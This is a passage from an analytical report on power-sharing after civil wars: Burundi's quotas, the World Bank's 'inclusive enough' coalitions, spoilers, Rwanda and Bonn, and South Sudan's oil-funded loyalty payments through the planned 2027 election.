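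Burundi's rules partly address this objection. No more than two of any three consecutive candidates on a party's list may belong to the same ethnic group, so a Hutu party has to recruit Tutsi candidates and campaign alongside them. UPRONA and FRODEBU, Ndadaye's old party, were opponents in the 1993 election, which largely followed ethnic lines. In May 2026 both joined other opposition parties in demanding talks with the government, according to Swissinfo's *La oposición de Burundi pide un diálogo nacional inclusivo*. Still, quotas have not ended discrimination. allAfrica's *Burundian Diplomat Speaks Out On Anti-Tutsi Discrimination* (2026), an article hostile to Burundi's government, reports that a Burundian diplomat at the African Union said that month that Tutsi still faced it.

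Some wider evidence also favours quotas. *Safeguarding Democracy* (Graham, Miller and Strøm 2017) found that ethnic quotas helped democracies survive, but only in countries that had been through a conflict. Perhaps quotas do more good than harm only where people have recently killed each other over ethnicity.

Cammett and Malesky prefer closed-list elections, in which voters choose a party's list rather than individual candidates. They found that countries using this system after a civil war had better government and longer peace. They suggest this is partly because disciplined parties can check a president. Iraq moved from closed to open lists in 2009, and officials then banned 511 candidates over alleged ties to Saddam Hussein's party, including people who had already held important posts without trouble. But in Burundi, which uses closed lists, party leaders decide who gets a realistic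 chance of a seat, so when one party holds the whole chamber, party discipline strengthens the president.

### Commissions and dialogue after the signing

No agreement anticipates every dispute. If the Delta's fighters arrive at their camp two weeks late because a flood washed out the road, the Capital may suspect treachery. A joint commission that meets regularly can send someone to check the road. Fontana (2020) repeated the analysis in Hartzell and Hoddie's 2007 book on power-sharing, *Crafting Peace*, and found that commissions, which earlier work had overlooked, mattered for long-term peace.

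Fontana also worked on the University of Birmingham's *Learning from Failure*, which combined large datasets of peace agreements with fourteen peace processes that had relapsed into violence and later reached a negotiated end. The fourteen include Burundi, Liberia, Sierra Leone, Aceh and four conflicts in the Philippines. *Mechanisms for Dialogue*, the project's 2022 paper for the United States Institute of Peace, presented lasting channels for talks as a way to prevent another civil war. The project's researchers think these channels help people notice local tensions early and adjust the settlement as needs change.

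The project's headline figure is for UN leadership of the peace process combined with provisions for including women in post-conflict society, which together reduced the probability of renewed conflict by 37 per cent. By the researchers' count, a third of conflicts within states recur within five years of a peace accord, and a 37 per cent cut would lower that to about 21 per cent. The fourteen cases can show how negotiators recovered from a failure, but all of them eventually reached a settlement, so they provide little evidence about why other relapsed wars did not. Heavy fighting has since resumed in two of the cases, Mali and Myanmar.

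A standing body is also of limited use if the stronger party has no reason to attend. In May, the Burundian opposition asked for a national dialogue on the irregularities of 2025 and electoral reform, and said that preparing for another vote without that dialogue would be premature. The electoral commission kept to its timetable, and six months later it rejected Rwasa's candidacy.

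## How many factions a deal must include

Burundi's Arusha agreement left out the largest rebel movement, which joined the settlement three years later and has governed since 2005. Mediators often have to choose between signing with the factions that are ready and waiting for all of them. A faction left out may keep fighting, but each one included wants a share of the money, and if each also gets a veto, the government may be unable to decide anything.

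### The World Bank's doctrine

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2011* proposed that a coalition need only be "inclusive enough". Bank staff reviewed almost 30 countries that had tried to escape violence, some successfully and some not. Fearon was one of the outside contributors.

According to *Violence, Development, and the Making of the World Development Report 2011*, Bruce Jones, one of the report's three main drafters, told Gilman that its basic thesis was that violence leaves behind a commitment problem that can last for generations.

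The Bank contrasts inclusive-enough coalitions with elite pacts, which are personal agreements between powerful people, often held together by coercion and patronage. It accepts that a pact can bring short-term security, but argues that violence often returns unless the pact broadens and impersonal institutions develop. An inclusive-enough coalition also brings in groups such as local governments, businesses, trade unions and civil society, so the Bank's term covers both horizontal and vertical inclusion.

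The Bank considers a coalition inclusive enough when it contains the parties needed to restore confidence and change institutions, and when people in the country accept the reasons for leaving others out. For example, a group may be left out because it lost an election, or because its abuses convinced the population that it had given up its right to take part.

Sierra Leone is one of the Bank's examples. The Lomé agreement of 1999 brought the Revolutionary United Front, a rebel army notorious for cutting off civilians' hands, into the government. The arrangement collapsed in 2000 after further abuses. The Bank still thinks the agreement was necessary, because it persuaded the rebel leaders to stop fighting and brought them to the capital, where others could watch them.

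In Colombia, after the FARC broke the terms of peace talks that ended in 2002, the government built a coalition of soldiers, civil servants, businesses and civil society groups behind a military campaign against it. The World Bank presented this as a successful exclusion in 2011. But in 2016 the government signed an accord with a much weaker FARC, so the exclusion turned out to be temporary.

The Bank also warns against including too many people. Cabinets in rich, peaceful countries usually have 15 to 20 members. Governments that put stability first, as in Kenya and Zimbabwe, often appoint more and find it harder to make decisions.

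### Signals and commitments

Leaders also have to convince people that they will behave differently. The Bank separates signals, which show that a leader intends to break with the past, from commitment mechanisms, which make it difficult to go back. The first president elected after Nicaragua's peace agreement sent a signal by keeping the army's chief of staff in his post. This reassured the side she had just defeated in the election that she would not use her victory to restart the war.

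The settlement in Aceh, an Indonesian province where the Free Aceh Movement had fought for independence for about 30 years, contained several commitment mechanisms. In 2005 the movement agreed to disband its 3,000 fighters. The government agreed to withdraw troops brought in from elsewhere, allow local political parties and leave the province 70 per cent of its income from oil, gas and other natural resources. Indonesia's parliament put many of these terms into law the next year, and monitors from Europe and South-East Asia supervised the disarmament. But the monitors left in December 2006, and parliament could still amend the law. The mechanisms made it more embarrassing, but not impossible, for the government to break its promises.

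Liberia gave foreigners a more direct role from 2005, when it began requiring international experts to countersign decisions in ministries and state companies. Government revenue rose from $84.5 million in 2005–06 to a projected $347 million in 2010–11. President Ellen Johnson Sirleaf complained that the scheme did too little to train Liberians, which made the improvement less likely to last after the experts left.

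The Bank's consultations suggested that a new government should produce two or three visible results in its first year. Johnson Sirleaf's government kept its promise to restore electricity in the capital within a year.

### Matching benefits to power

In the British synthesis of 21 country studies, Cheng and colleagues argue that violence stabilises only when the division of jobs, money and opportunities matches the distribution of power. On this view, a faction's ability to wreck the deal matters more than whether it deserves a place in it.

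The Stabilisation Unit's *Supporting Elite Bargains to Reduce Violent Conflict* turned this into advice for British officials. If their priority is to reduce violence, they should include elites as widely as possible at first and try not to let other aims, such as counter-terrorism, rule out a stabilising bargain. They should then cautiously encourage wider inclusion, because otherwise the bargain is likely to narrow and war may return.

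Cheng and her co-authors found three broad paths after an elite bargain.

| Path | What happens | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Return to violence | The bargain breaks down and large-scale fighting resumes | South Sudan, Afghanistan, Sri Lanka |
| Elite capture | The bargain holds, but its members keep most of the benefits of peace | Guatemala, Tajikistan |
| Developmental peace | The bargain holds and widens, and living conditions improve | No country went straight to this; Nepal, Northern Ireland and Sierra Leone moved part of the way |

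Some bargains broke down because power was shifting too fast for any division of it to last, and others because a powerful faction had no share. In Sri Lanka, according to the synthesis, a party used negotiations to gain strength for the next round of fighting. In Darfur in 2006, leaders signed under heavy international pressure and then could not impose the deal in the areas they controlled.

Elite capture was the most common result where bargains held, and in some countries it was the reason the bargains lasted. Guatemala's elites negotiated because they expected to do better in peace than in war. Many of them did, partly through land concessions for mines, dams and export crops that pushed small farmers off their land. In 2012 the poorest 40 per cent of Guatemalans lived on $1.50 a day, down from $1.60 a decade earlier.

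No case went directly from war to developmental peace, and Cheng and her co-authors think that trying to speed up the transition is dangerous. Where wartime leaders stay in charge, they tend to capture the benefits. A sharper break with the wartime order gives everyone else a better chance of benefiting, but it also widens the gap between the agreement and the real balance of power. Most of the progress they found came through successive small bargains that gradually extended what people could demand.

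The evidence for the matching rule is weaker than its confident wording suggests. The 21 studies were desk-based and had no independent measure of power to compare with the benefits. Meehan (2018) reviewed the wider literature for the same project in *What are the key factors that affect the securing and sustaining of an initial deal*, and complained that scholars made big and contradictory claims from poor data. He found few studies of informal bargains, and even fewer that examined in depth why some bargains reduced violence.

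### Peace among those who sign

The Bank bases its case for incomplete coalitions partly on work by Desirée Nilsson, who also co-wrote *From Words to Deeds*. In *Partial Peace* (2008), she tested the common belief that peace lasts longer if every rebel group signs. She used data on how the government and each rebel group behaved in internal conflicts after the Cold War, so she could separate fighting between signatories from fighting with groups that had not signed.

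Leaving a group out made no difference to whether the signatories kept the peace with one another, even if the excluded group went on fighting. Nilsson explains that the signatories know who is missing when they sign, and have already taken the likely consequences into account.

For example, the Delta gets $400 million a year from its deal with the Capital and could expect only $320 million from a war. It knows that the mountain faction will keep raiding its pipelines, costing it about $30 million a year. The deal is still worth $370 million, so the Delta signs, and it has no reason to reconsider when the raids come because it expected them. It might reconsider if the raids cost more than $80 million a year and it could stop them by joining the mountain faction against the Capital.

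Signatories choose which partial deals to make, and they probably avoid those that an outsider could easily wreck. Nilsson's result therefore doesn't show that mediators can safely leave out whomever they like. It also concerns only peace between the signatories, not peace in the whole country. The War Prevention Initiative summarises the opposing theory that excluded groups have to keep fighting for gains that the others can negotiate. Signatories can keep the peace with each other while excluded groups fight on in the same war. The Bank cites Nilsson in support of its view that minimally inclusive pacts can promote peace, but peace between signatories does little for civilians attacked by groups that never signed.

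### Spoilers

Some factions would attack an agreement even if it included them. Stedman (1997), in *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, called them spoilers, meaning leaders and parties who think a negotiated peace threatens their power, interests or worldview, and who use violence to undermine it.

He divided spoilers by their aims. A limited spoiler wants something specific that mediators may be able to offer, such as an amnesty. A greedy spoiler raises or lowers its demands depending on how much it stands to lose by pursuing them, so it will settle if war becomes damaging enough. A total spoiler wants all the power and will not compromise, so no agreement can accommodate it.

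Stedman's chapter in the National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000) also distinguishes spoilers outside an agreement from those inside it, who sign and then fail to carry out important obligations. It matters too whether the problem is the leader or his followers, since replacing the leader may be enough if his followers want peace.

Mediators have to identify a spoiler's type before they know how to respond, but all three types may carry out the same kinds of attack at first. In *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, Stedman argues that the response of international actors largely determines whether spoilers succeed. He warns that outside organisations often misjudge a group because they have already made promises to it or routinely assume that it is acting in good faith.

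The term "spoiler" can also hide mediators' mistakes. *Peace building and spoilers*, an article in *Conflict, Security and Development*, argues that an imposed or badly designed peace process can itself encourage spoiling. Meehan similarly observes that explanations for failed interventions usually focus on the people in the conflict, including spoilers, and seldom on the interveners.

### Rwanda, 1993–94

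Rwanda's civil war began in October 1990, when the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army of mostly Tutsi exiles, invaded from Uganda. In August 1993 the RPF signed a peace agreement with the government of President Juvénal Habyarimana, a Hutu. The agreement gave the RPF and Habyarimana's party five ministries each and divided another eleven among four opposition parties. The RPF would provide 40 per cent of the soldiers and half of the officers in a merged army.

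The main party left out was the Coalition for the Defence of the Republic (CDR), a Hutu extremist party that opposed sharing power with the RPF. By March 1994 foreign diplomats wanted to give the CDR a seat in the transitional assembly, hoping it would do less harm inside than outside, but the RPF refused.

On 6 April unknown attackers shot down Habyarimana's plane, killing him. Extremists in the army and presidential guard murdered the prime minister the next day and then led a genocide that killed at least half a million people in about a hundred days, most of them Tutsi. The genocide ended when the RPF won the war.

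The Bank's doctrine would probably have allowed the exclusion of the CDR, which preached hatred of Tutsi. Giving the CDR a seat would probably not have prevented the genocide, because it was asking for one of 70 seats and many of the organisers already had a place in the deal through Habyarimana's party and the army. The National Academies chapter uses Habyarimana as an example of an inside spoiler, because he signed the agreement and then failed to implement it.

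These men stood to lose much more than a seat. RPF officers would have taken half the commands in the new army, which would have had no room for thousands of government soldiers. Two months after the signing, Tutsi officers in Burundi murdered President Ndadaye, and Rwandan extremists could cite his death as proof that a shared army would be dangerous. If the extremists were what Stedman calls total spoilers, only force could have stopped them.

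It is hard to say whether the agreement matched the balance of power. The RPF had advanced close to the capital in February 1993, so its half of the officers' posts may have reflected its military strength. But Tutsi were a small minority, and the RPF would have struggled to win an election. Clapham (1998), in *Rwanda*, argues that mediators were following a standard method, which treats all parties to a conflict as broadly equal and seeks terms they can all accept. They applied it conscientiously, but it failed to avert the genocide.

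### Bonn, 2001

Afghanistan's 2001 settlement excluded the Taliban, who had just lost a war. American bombing and the Northern Alliance, a coalition of Afghan armed factions, had driven them from Kabul in November. On 5 December, four Afghan delegations meeting in Bonn agreed on an interim government under Hamid Karzai. The Northern Alliance took more than half the posts, including defence, interior and foreign affairs. Nobody represented the Taliban, who gave up Kandahar, their last major city, two days later.

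Cheng and colleagues call this a fundamental mismatch, because the Taliban still had armed strength and their own income from drugs, smuggling and supporters in the Middle East. The mismatch was easier to see in 2018 than in 2001, when the Taliban's leaders were in hiding and many fighters had gone home. But even in 2001, an observer could have seen that the Taliban had followers in the rural south and could regroup across the long border with Pakistan.

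Bonn also fits Nilsson's result well. The signatories fought each other in some local battles, especially in the north, but did not return to full-scale war. They kept sharing power in Kabul as the war with the Taliban grew, until the Taliban overthrew the government in 2021.

Nobody knows whether an offer to the Taliban in 2001 would have worked. Some Taliban leaders reportedly asked Karzai for terms that December and were willing to go home in return for an amnesty, but the United States opposed a deal. If the reports are right, these leaders had limited aims at the time, and hunting them afterward may have made them harder to satisfy. Lakhdar Brahimi, who chaired the Bonn talks for the United Nations, later said he should have spoken to the Taliban in 2002 and 2003.

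Even the winning side, the Northern Alliance, left out some of its own members. Most of its top leaders received national or provincial posts but abandoned many of their junior commanders, some of whom joined militias or the drug trade. A mediator counting factions would have recorded these commanders as included because their faction was.

### Deciding what is enough beforehand

The most serious objection to "inclusive enough" is that people can tell whether a coalition qualifies only afterwards. The Bank's definition refers to the parties needed to restore confidence, so by definition a coalition included them if confidence returns and left somebody out if war returns. The matching rule has the same weakness.

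Examples don't give a reliable number either. Cheng and her co-authors credit Northern Ireland's Good Friday Agreement partly to the inclusion of all the major parties, after earlier attempts had failed without one of them. But they also report that excluding the jihadist group al-Shabaab helped unite other Somali leaders who had little else in common.

Leaders can make a reasonable decision without knowing how it will turn out, which partly answers the objection. In the earlier example, a war with the mountain faction would cost the Capital and the Delta $280 million a year on average, while buying it off would cost $35 million. Assuming that payment would prevent a rebellion, they should pay if they think the faction otherwise has more than a one-in-eight chance of rebelling. They may still be wrong, but an outsider could check their estimate against the faction's weapons, income and foreign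 allies before any fighting began.

This rule becomes expensive if there are many such factions. Paying ten of them would cost $350 million and would soon give an eleventh a reason to buy rifles. The Bank's advice to change the coalition over time may help, since leaders can admit a group later if they have underestimated it. But by then the group may want more, or may no longer want to negotiate.

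### When insiders keep others out

Another objection is that a narrow deal may never widen. Heaven and colleagues report that such bargains tend to become entrenched, and that new members often join in the existing corruption. Politicians from Nepal's Madhesi minority at first demanded self-government and development for the southern plains, but according to Cheng and her co-authors, joining the capital's patronage networks gradually weakened those demands. The advice to include armed elites now and everyone else later therefore has its own commitment problem, because the elites who promise to open up the system may later be strong enough to refuse.

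In *The World Bank's World Development Report 2011 on conflict, security and development*, Jones and Rodgers (2011) made the related argument that the Bank wanted legitimate institutions but judged their legitimacy by how well they limited violence rather than by whether they represented people. They also thought diplomatic caution had kept the Bank from saying much about the causes of violence, especially class and inequality.

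Defenders of elite deals can answer that a corrupt peace is usually better than another war, and that leaders sometimes reach a point where they can no longer ignore everyone else. Cheng and her co-authors see signs of this in Nepal, Malaysia, Northern Ireland and Sierra Leone, where politicians increasingly needed wide public support and found it harder to return to violence. Heaven and her colleagues add that a broader coalition contains more potential allies for reformers. But they say that elites usually open up only when they feel secure, and that security can also make them content with the status quo.

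### Women and civil society

Unarmed groups get little when a deal distributes benefits according to each group's power to cause trouble. Women lose out especially often, since few of them command armed groups. Cheng and colleagues warn that a deal between armed elites can reverse gains women made during a war, when many took on roles previously closed to them.

The World Bank gives several examples of women helping to make peace. During Liberia's peace talks in 2003, a women's movement barricaded delegates inside their meeting rooms, which led the mediators to set deadlines and secure agreements. In Bougainville, an island region of Papua New Guinea, women's delegations negotiated with the rebels and set up local peace areas. In southern Sudan in 1999, women in a church council organised a meeting at which the Dinka and Nuer peoples agreed to share water, fishing grounds and pasture, three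 of the main causes of dispute between them.

These are success stories chosen by the Bank, so they can't show how often such efforts work. But they suggest that civil society groups can pressure armed leaders to settle and can address local quarrels that sharing out ministries would not. These groups can also tell mediators whether a leader's followers will accept the deal, which nobody seems to have established in Darfur.

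Adding more people to the talks can slow them down. The Bank's compromise is to let civil society groups attend while deferring to political leaders on some decisions at first. This keeps the talks manageable but makes it easy for armed leaders to ignore everyone else. Heaven and her colleagues point out that women are better represented in civil society than in armed groups or state institutions, and so may have more influence by seeking foreign pressure on the leaders. That influence will probably weaken once the agreement is signed and the mediators leave.

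## Peace paid for with revenue, and what happens when it falls

Every armed group in a bargain expects an income from it, so a government that includes more groups needs more money. South Sudan's leaders avoided a full civil war among themselves for almost eight years, largely by putting former enemies on the army's payroll. In January 2012 the country stopped producing oil, its main source of revenue. Less than two years later, the army split and civil war began.

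### The market for loyalty

De Waal (2014), who had watched South Sudanese politicians at close range for more than twenty years, gives the best-known financial explanation of this war in *When kleptocracy becomes insolvent*. He describes a "political marketplace" in which a ruler buys the loyalty of commanders and provincial leaders at prices that depend on supply and demand. Whether the ruler can keep doing so depends on how much money he receives, how many others are bidding for the same people, and how well he manages the business.

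Suppose a neighbouring country offers the Delta's commander $450 million a year to change sides. The Capital's $400 million is no longer enough, so the Capital has to match the offer or risk losing him. If the neighbour later loses interest, the commander's price falls to the $320 million he could get by fighting alone in the earlier example. Removing a rival bidder can therefore help a ruler as much as finding more oil.

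A commander who wants a higher price for his loyalty can rebel. South Sudanese call this a "rent-seeking rebellion", and de Waal describes a regular cycle in which the commander mutinies with enough men to make the government negotiate. The government attacks him, and often civilians from his community, to make him accept less. After many deaths the two sides settle, the commander gets a government or army post, and his followers join the army. General Peter Gatdet defected several times, and David Yau Yau staged two rebellions in the eastern state of Jonglei.

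Fearon's account of bluffing fits this cycle, but the settlement creates a new problem, because every other commander can see that rebellion was rewarded. A local chief told de Waal that the government "listens better to people doing bad things".

### The solvency condition

De Waal divides a ruler's spending into the cost of his own security, a "political budget" for loyalty payments, and public services. The first two keep him in power, so schools and clinics get whatever is left. His argument implies a solvency condition. If R is the ruler's income, S the cost of his own security and L the total of all loyalty payments, the arrangement can last only while

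R ≥ S + L.

Suppose the Capital collects $1 billion a year from oil. It spends $100 million on the presidential guard, $400 million on the Delta and $350 million on its own generals and allied militias, which leaves $150 million for public services. If income falls to $700 million, the Capital is $150 million short even after cutting all spending on public services. Even with those cuts, it also runs short if oil income holds steady but competing offers raise the price of loyalty from the Delta, generals and militias by more than 20 per cent.

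The form of the payment also matters. If the Delta gets 40 per cent of the oil income instead of a fixed sum, its payment falls automatically to $280 million, and the Capital is only $30 million short. But the Delta's commander then has $120 million less to pay the same 8,000 fighters, so some of the danger shifts from the Capital to the Delta.

A ruler can make up for lost revenue for a while by spending reserves or borrowing. A ruling party that owns businesses may have a steadier income, but South Sudan's leaders relied overwhelmingly on oil. Having enough money isn't always sufficient to keep the peace, because a rival may want the presidency itself and refuse to settle for a salary.

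### The deals of 2005 and 2006

The Comprehensive Peace Agreement of January 2005 ended Sudan's second civil war, which had begun in 1983, by dividing power and oil between the government in Khartoum and the Sudan People's Liberation Movement (SPLM), the main southern rebel group. Southern Sudan would govern itself, receive half of the income from its oil, and vote on independence in 2011. The SPLM's finance office had managed about $100,000, while the ministry that replaced it handled more than $1.5 billion a year.

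John Garang, the SPLM's leader, died a few months after the agreement, and Salva Kiir succeeded him. Kiir wanted independence, but Khartoum could pay the southern militias it had financed during the war to disrupt the vote. The agreement had left these militias out, and together they had more men and better weapons than the SPLM's own army, the SPLA.

In January 2006 Kiir signed the Juba Agreement with Paulino Matiep, the senior commander of the Khartoum-backed South Sudan Defence Forces, and brought Matiep's fighters into the SPLA. Soon afterwards the southern legislature doubled a private's pay to $150 a month, twice what a private in Sudan's army earned. It raised the pay again to $220 as the referendum approached.

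The SPLA had at most 40,000 fighters in 2004, but by 2011 it had about 240,000 people on its payroll. Even at a private's wage of $220 a month, they would have cost $634 million a year. An army of 40,000 at $150 a month would have cost only $72 million, and most of the difference comes from the extra names on the payroll rather than the higher pay. The estimate is consistent with total defence spending of about $1.05 billion in 2011, since wages and allowances usually took more than four fifths of the defence budget.

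An internal SPLA audit found at least 40,000 "ghost soldiers", names that commanders had invented and whose pay they kept. Craze (2023), in *Making Markets*, puts the ghosts at half the payroll. At a private's wage, their pay came to between $106 million and $317 million a year. This fraud was also one of the main ways Kiir paid his generals.

Matiep's men account for little of the growth. Craze reports estimates of 10,000 to 30,000 for his force before the merger. The rest of the growth came from other militiamen, former soldiers of the Sudanese army, new recruits, ghost soldiers, and people the government thought might otherwise rebel.

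The spending achieved its purpose. A former head of Sudan's national security service complained that southern militias had become too expensive for Khartoum, and in 2011 almost 99 per cent of voters chose independence. De Waal thinks the 2006 deal most likely prevented a civil war in the south. But the deal didn't produce the kind of merged army that Jarstad and Nilsson associated with lasting peace, because most commanders kept control of their own troops and territory.

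### The oil shutdown

South Sudan became independent in July 2011 with most of the oil, but the only export pipeline ran through Sudan, and the two governments had not agreed on a fee for using it. South Sudan exported oil for some months without paying, and in December Sudan began taking some of the oil. In January 2012 South Sudan stopped all its oil production.

De Waal was advising the African Union's mediators at the time. At a summit on 27 January, Ethiopia's prime minister announced that both presidents were ready to sign a compromise. Kiir then said that his delegation was still discussing it. That evening his chief negotiator, Pagan Amum, told journalists that the talks were over. Pagan had explained his reasoning to de Waal six days earlier, saying that South Sudan had enough cash for eight months and that Sudan's government would fall before then. A World Bank official who met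 Kiir and his ministers a month later concluded that they had not understood what the shutdown would do to the economy.

| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | $15.2 billion | $19.1 billion | $10.2 billion |
| Government spending | $2.56 billion | $3.27 billion | $2.79 billion |
| Defence spending | $736 million | $1,047 million | $964 million |
| Defence as a share of government spending | 28.7% | 32.0% | 34.6% |

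The government passed an emergency budget meant to halve public spending, but the army ignored it. Defence spending fell by 8 per cent in 2012 and all other spending by 18 per cent, as one would expect under the solvency argument from a ruler who pays for loyalty first.

To cover the gap, the government spent $2 billion of reserves and borrowed an estimated $4.5 billion against future oil. The finance minister later told de Waal that he didn't know how officials had negotiated most of the loans or where the money was. The loans helped for a while, but the government would have to repay them from the same oil income it needed to pay the commanders in later years.

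Sudan's government did not fall. Pagan had to accept slightly worse terms than those he had rejected, and the oil began to flow again in April 2013. By then Kiir had challengers inside his own party. In March, Pagan, Vice-President Riek Machar and Rebecca Nyandeng, Garang's widow, had each announced that they would seek the presidency. De Waal writes that Kiir could not afford to keep them in line. In July he dismissed Machar and most of the cabinet and replaced them with people who wanted less. Shooting broke out in the capital, Juba, on 15 December, and within two days the government, the party and the army had all split.

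The dates fit the solvency condition only loosely, because the war began eight months after oil production resumed, not when money was scarcest. De Waal's account can still explain the timing, since the reserves were gone and lenders had a claim on the new income. Craze adds that the abrupt shutdown had damaged the pipelines and that South Sudan owed Sudan late fees. But a struggle over the presidency could have led to the same events even in a country with plenty of cash.

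### Identity and leadership

Kiir is a Dinka and Machar a Nuer, and these are the country's two largest ethnic groups. Government soldiers killed many Nuer civilians in Juba in the first days of the war, and Nuer youths known as the White Army fought for Machar and plundered the town of Bor. Many observers saw the war as an ethnic one.

De Waal accepts that identity mattered, but he wants to explain why leaders turned to violence when they did. Commanders had built their units from their own ethnic groups because they expected more loyalty, so any fight between units could turn into an ethnic one. He also thinks Machar appealed to Nuer solidarity more openly than Kiir did to Dinka solidarity because Machar had less money to offer.

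Individual commanders' choices don't fit easily with either explanation. Craze points out that the Bul Nuer, a Nuer group in the oil-producing state of Unity, mostly fought for Kiir, who had offered their leaders money and control of the state, which a purely ethnic account can't easily explain. But most of Matiep's former Nuer generals joined Machar even though he had less to offer, so a purely financial account has difficulty too.

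Craze (2023) argues in a later paper, *Pay Day Loans and Backroom Empires*, that war was almost inevitable whether or not the oil had stopped, because the armed forces had become so ethnically divided. Kiir's circle distrusted the army's ordinary soldiers, most of whom it believed were Nuer, so it recruited separate Dinka militias that answered to Kiir's allies. The distrust was partly a result of the 2006 deal, which had brought thousands of Nuer fighters into the army. This fits well with Roessler's account of rivals who arm themselves inside a shared government. The salaries had kept former enemies in the same army but had given them no reason to trust each other once the pay stopped or someone else offered more.

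Leadership is harder to assess. De Waal writes that even a talented political manager would have struggled in 2013, and that Kiir wasn't one. Kiir dismissed his challengers all at once, which gave them a reason to unite. The shutdown looks like a blunder by Pagan and his allies, because it cut off the income the government relied on to pay for loyalty. De Waal admits that Pagan's logic "defies easy explanation".

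But it is easy to infer a leader's skill from the outcome, and this outcome was not so bad for Kiir himself. Craze observes that the war rid Kiir of allies he could no longer afford to pay and pushed his rivals far from Juba and its oil money, though Craze doesn't claim that Kiir planned this. Kiir still remained president long after most of the income that had held his coalition together was gone.

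### Ruling with less money

Craze puts South Sudan's oil earnings at $900 million a month in 2011 and a projected $30 million a month in 2020. The two figures probably measure different things, since the first would be more than three times government spending that year, but the fall was clearly enormous. Foreign diplomats told Craze they feared the country would break up among warlords. Instead, by 2016 Kiir's forces had overwhelmingly defeated the opposition in Unity and Upper Nile, two of the three states where it had been strongest.

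Part of the reason was that Kiir had become the only serious bidder for commanders' loyalty, so those unhappy with his offer had nowhere else to take their men. Uganda sent troops to defend him. Sudan, which had financed southern rebels for decades, now earned fees from Kiir's oil and gave Machar very little. Craze traces one Bul Nuer leader's 2016 rebellion to a quarrel over a payment, supposedly only a few million dollars, for organising raids.

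The war also reduced the number of people Kiir had to pay. Once Machar's generals had rebelled, the government could spend their share on others, including militias that had fought against it before 2013. So L in the solvency condition had fallen along with R.

Kiir secured much of the remaining loyalty with posts and licences instead of cash. In 2015 government-backed Bul Nuer militias raided the south of Unity and drove vast numbers of cattle north. In the eastern county of Maiwut, two opposition commanders were competing for control of the trade with Ethiopia. The government gave one of them, James Ochan Puot, weapons and intelligence on condition that he change sides. He did so in September 2019 and could then live off the trade. In Western Bahr el Ghazal, politicians took over land that the Fertit people had fled, built compounds on it and rented them to aid agencies for $2,000 to $10,000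 a month each.

If these licences are worth K to the people who hold them, the treasury needs to cover only S + L − K. The Capital could make up its $150 million shortfall by letting the Delta's commander tax the river traders for that amount and paying him that much less. The budget would balance, and the traders would bear the cost. The Capital could also revoke the licence later. Ochan depends on the government in much the same way, because the government could switch its support to his rival in Maiwut.

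Cash wages gave Kiir less control, since a payroll commits a government to paying everyone on it. He let inflation destroy the value of those wages. In 2011 a private earned $220 a month. By 2023, according to Craze's second paper, a police officer in the town of Yambio earned between $4 and $9 a month, if the money came at all, and a kilogram of goat meat cost $4. Soldiers sold equipment, worked in mines or took money from travellers at checkpoints. Favoured commanders received cash directly from the president's office.

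Craze's argument revises de Waal's more than it refutes it. Oil still provided 90 per cent of revenue in the 2021–22 budget, and the government kept borrowing against future production at high interest rates. The most important people in Juba still received money. Craze adds that a ruler who runs out of cash can pay his supporters with other people's property. The solvency condition therefore predicts when a paid coalition will split better than it predicts whether its ruler will fall. It also doesn't predict how much everyone else will suffer if he survives. Craze cites estimates that more than 380,000 people had died by 2020.

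He expected this system to be durable but violent. Groups such as the Shilluk and the Fertit would keep rebelling, because the elite was living on land taken from them. Factions within the government would keep fighting one another through local militias, as several did in Jonglei in 2020. The politicians and the United Nations mission described those clashes as violence between communities. UCDP's main conflict data largely excludes this kind of fighting.

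### From the 2018 agreement to the 2027 election

Kiir and Machar first agreed to share power in 2015. That deal collapsed in July 2016, when Kiir's forces chased Machar out of Juba. By the time they signed a second agreement in September 2018, Machar's side had already lost the war, and Craze calls the agreement a negotiated surrender. Its terms nonetheless treated the two forces as comparable, joining them in a single national army, and made Machar the first of five vice-presidents.

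Machar's commanders tried to rebuild their forces by promising recruits a wage in the future army. Kiir, who had seen what happened after 2006, did not want to pay for another large Nuer force. The government left the camps without enough food or water, and many recruits went home. In 2020, soon after Machar returned to office, several of his generals defected to the government, which could offer them money and ranks. Completing the merger would also have been risky for Kiir, because there were more commanders than posts and he would have had to leave some of them out.

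The ministries that Machar's party held had little to spend. Between July and September 2022, the ministries that Kiir's side controlled spent four times as much as those under the opposition.

In early 2024 a break in the main pipeline through Sudan, which was by then at war itself, cut off most of South Sudan's oil exports for about a year. Fighting between government and opposition forces escalated in early 2025. Machar's followers had been getting very little of the oil money even before the pipeline broke, so the escalation may not be another example of the solvency condition.

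The government put Machar under house arrest in March 2025. Prosecutors accuse him and seven others of treason, murder and crimes against humanity over an attack on an army garrison at Nasir, in the north-east. All eight deny the charges. Kiir suspended him as first vice-president that September. allAfrica's *Sud-Soudan* (2026) reports that Machar testified for the third time on 28 October 2026, at the 125th hearing of what he calls a political trial.

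By then the government he had belonged to no longer existed. On 22 September 2026 Kiir dissolved it, along with the national legislature and the state governments, and appointed caretaker ministers to serve until an election on 22 December. Xinhua's *South Sudan president dissolves transitional gov't ahead of December elections* (2026) reports that amendments to the election law removed every vice-president appointed under the 2018 agreement but allowed Kiir to stay in office until the winner is sworn in. Other changes allowed the vote to go ahead without the permanent constitution and census the agreement had required.

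ABC Color's *El presidente sursudanés anuncia la disolución de su Gobierno* (2026) quotes Kiir, in Spanish, as saying that the agreement "has not collapsed". He has a point about the dissolution, which was part of the planned route to an election. But in ABC News' *South Sudan president dissolves transitional government ahead of delayed elections* (2026), South Sudanese policy analyst Abraham Awolich says that dissolving the government all at once, without a new political settlement, violates the agreement. He calls the election a smokescreen for one-man rule. Machar lost his guaranteed post before anyone had voted, whereas Taylor's rivals in Liberia lost theirs because he won an election.

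On 14 November, the day voter registration was due to start, the election commission moved the vote to 11 February 2027 without giving a reason. Radio Generation's *February 2027* reports that the commission had received only $21 million of the $276 million it needed, and that Machar's detention was a major obstacle to bringing opposition groups into talks. ABC News' *South Sudan postpones first national elections again, to February 2027* (2026) describes primaries across the country in Kiir's party but little electoral activity in the others. Candidates must submit their nominations between 14 and 20 December. Kiir is expected to stand, but in September it was still unclear whether Machar would.

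## Outside guarantors and peacekeepers

South Sudan has had United Nations peacekeepers since it became independent in 2011. When war broke out in December 2013, tens of thousands of civilians fled to the peacekeepers' bases, which probably saved many of their lives. But the peacekeepers could not hold the country's army together, and they did not save Riek Machar's place in the government. An outsider that protects civilians may have neither the means nor the wish to enforce a bargain between elites.

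### How an outsider makes a promise credible

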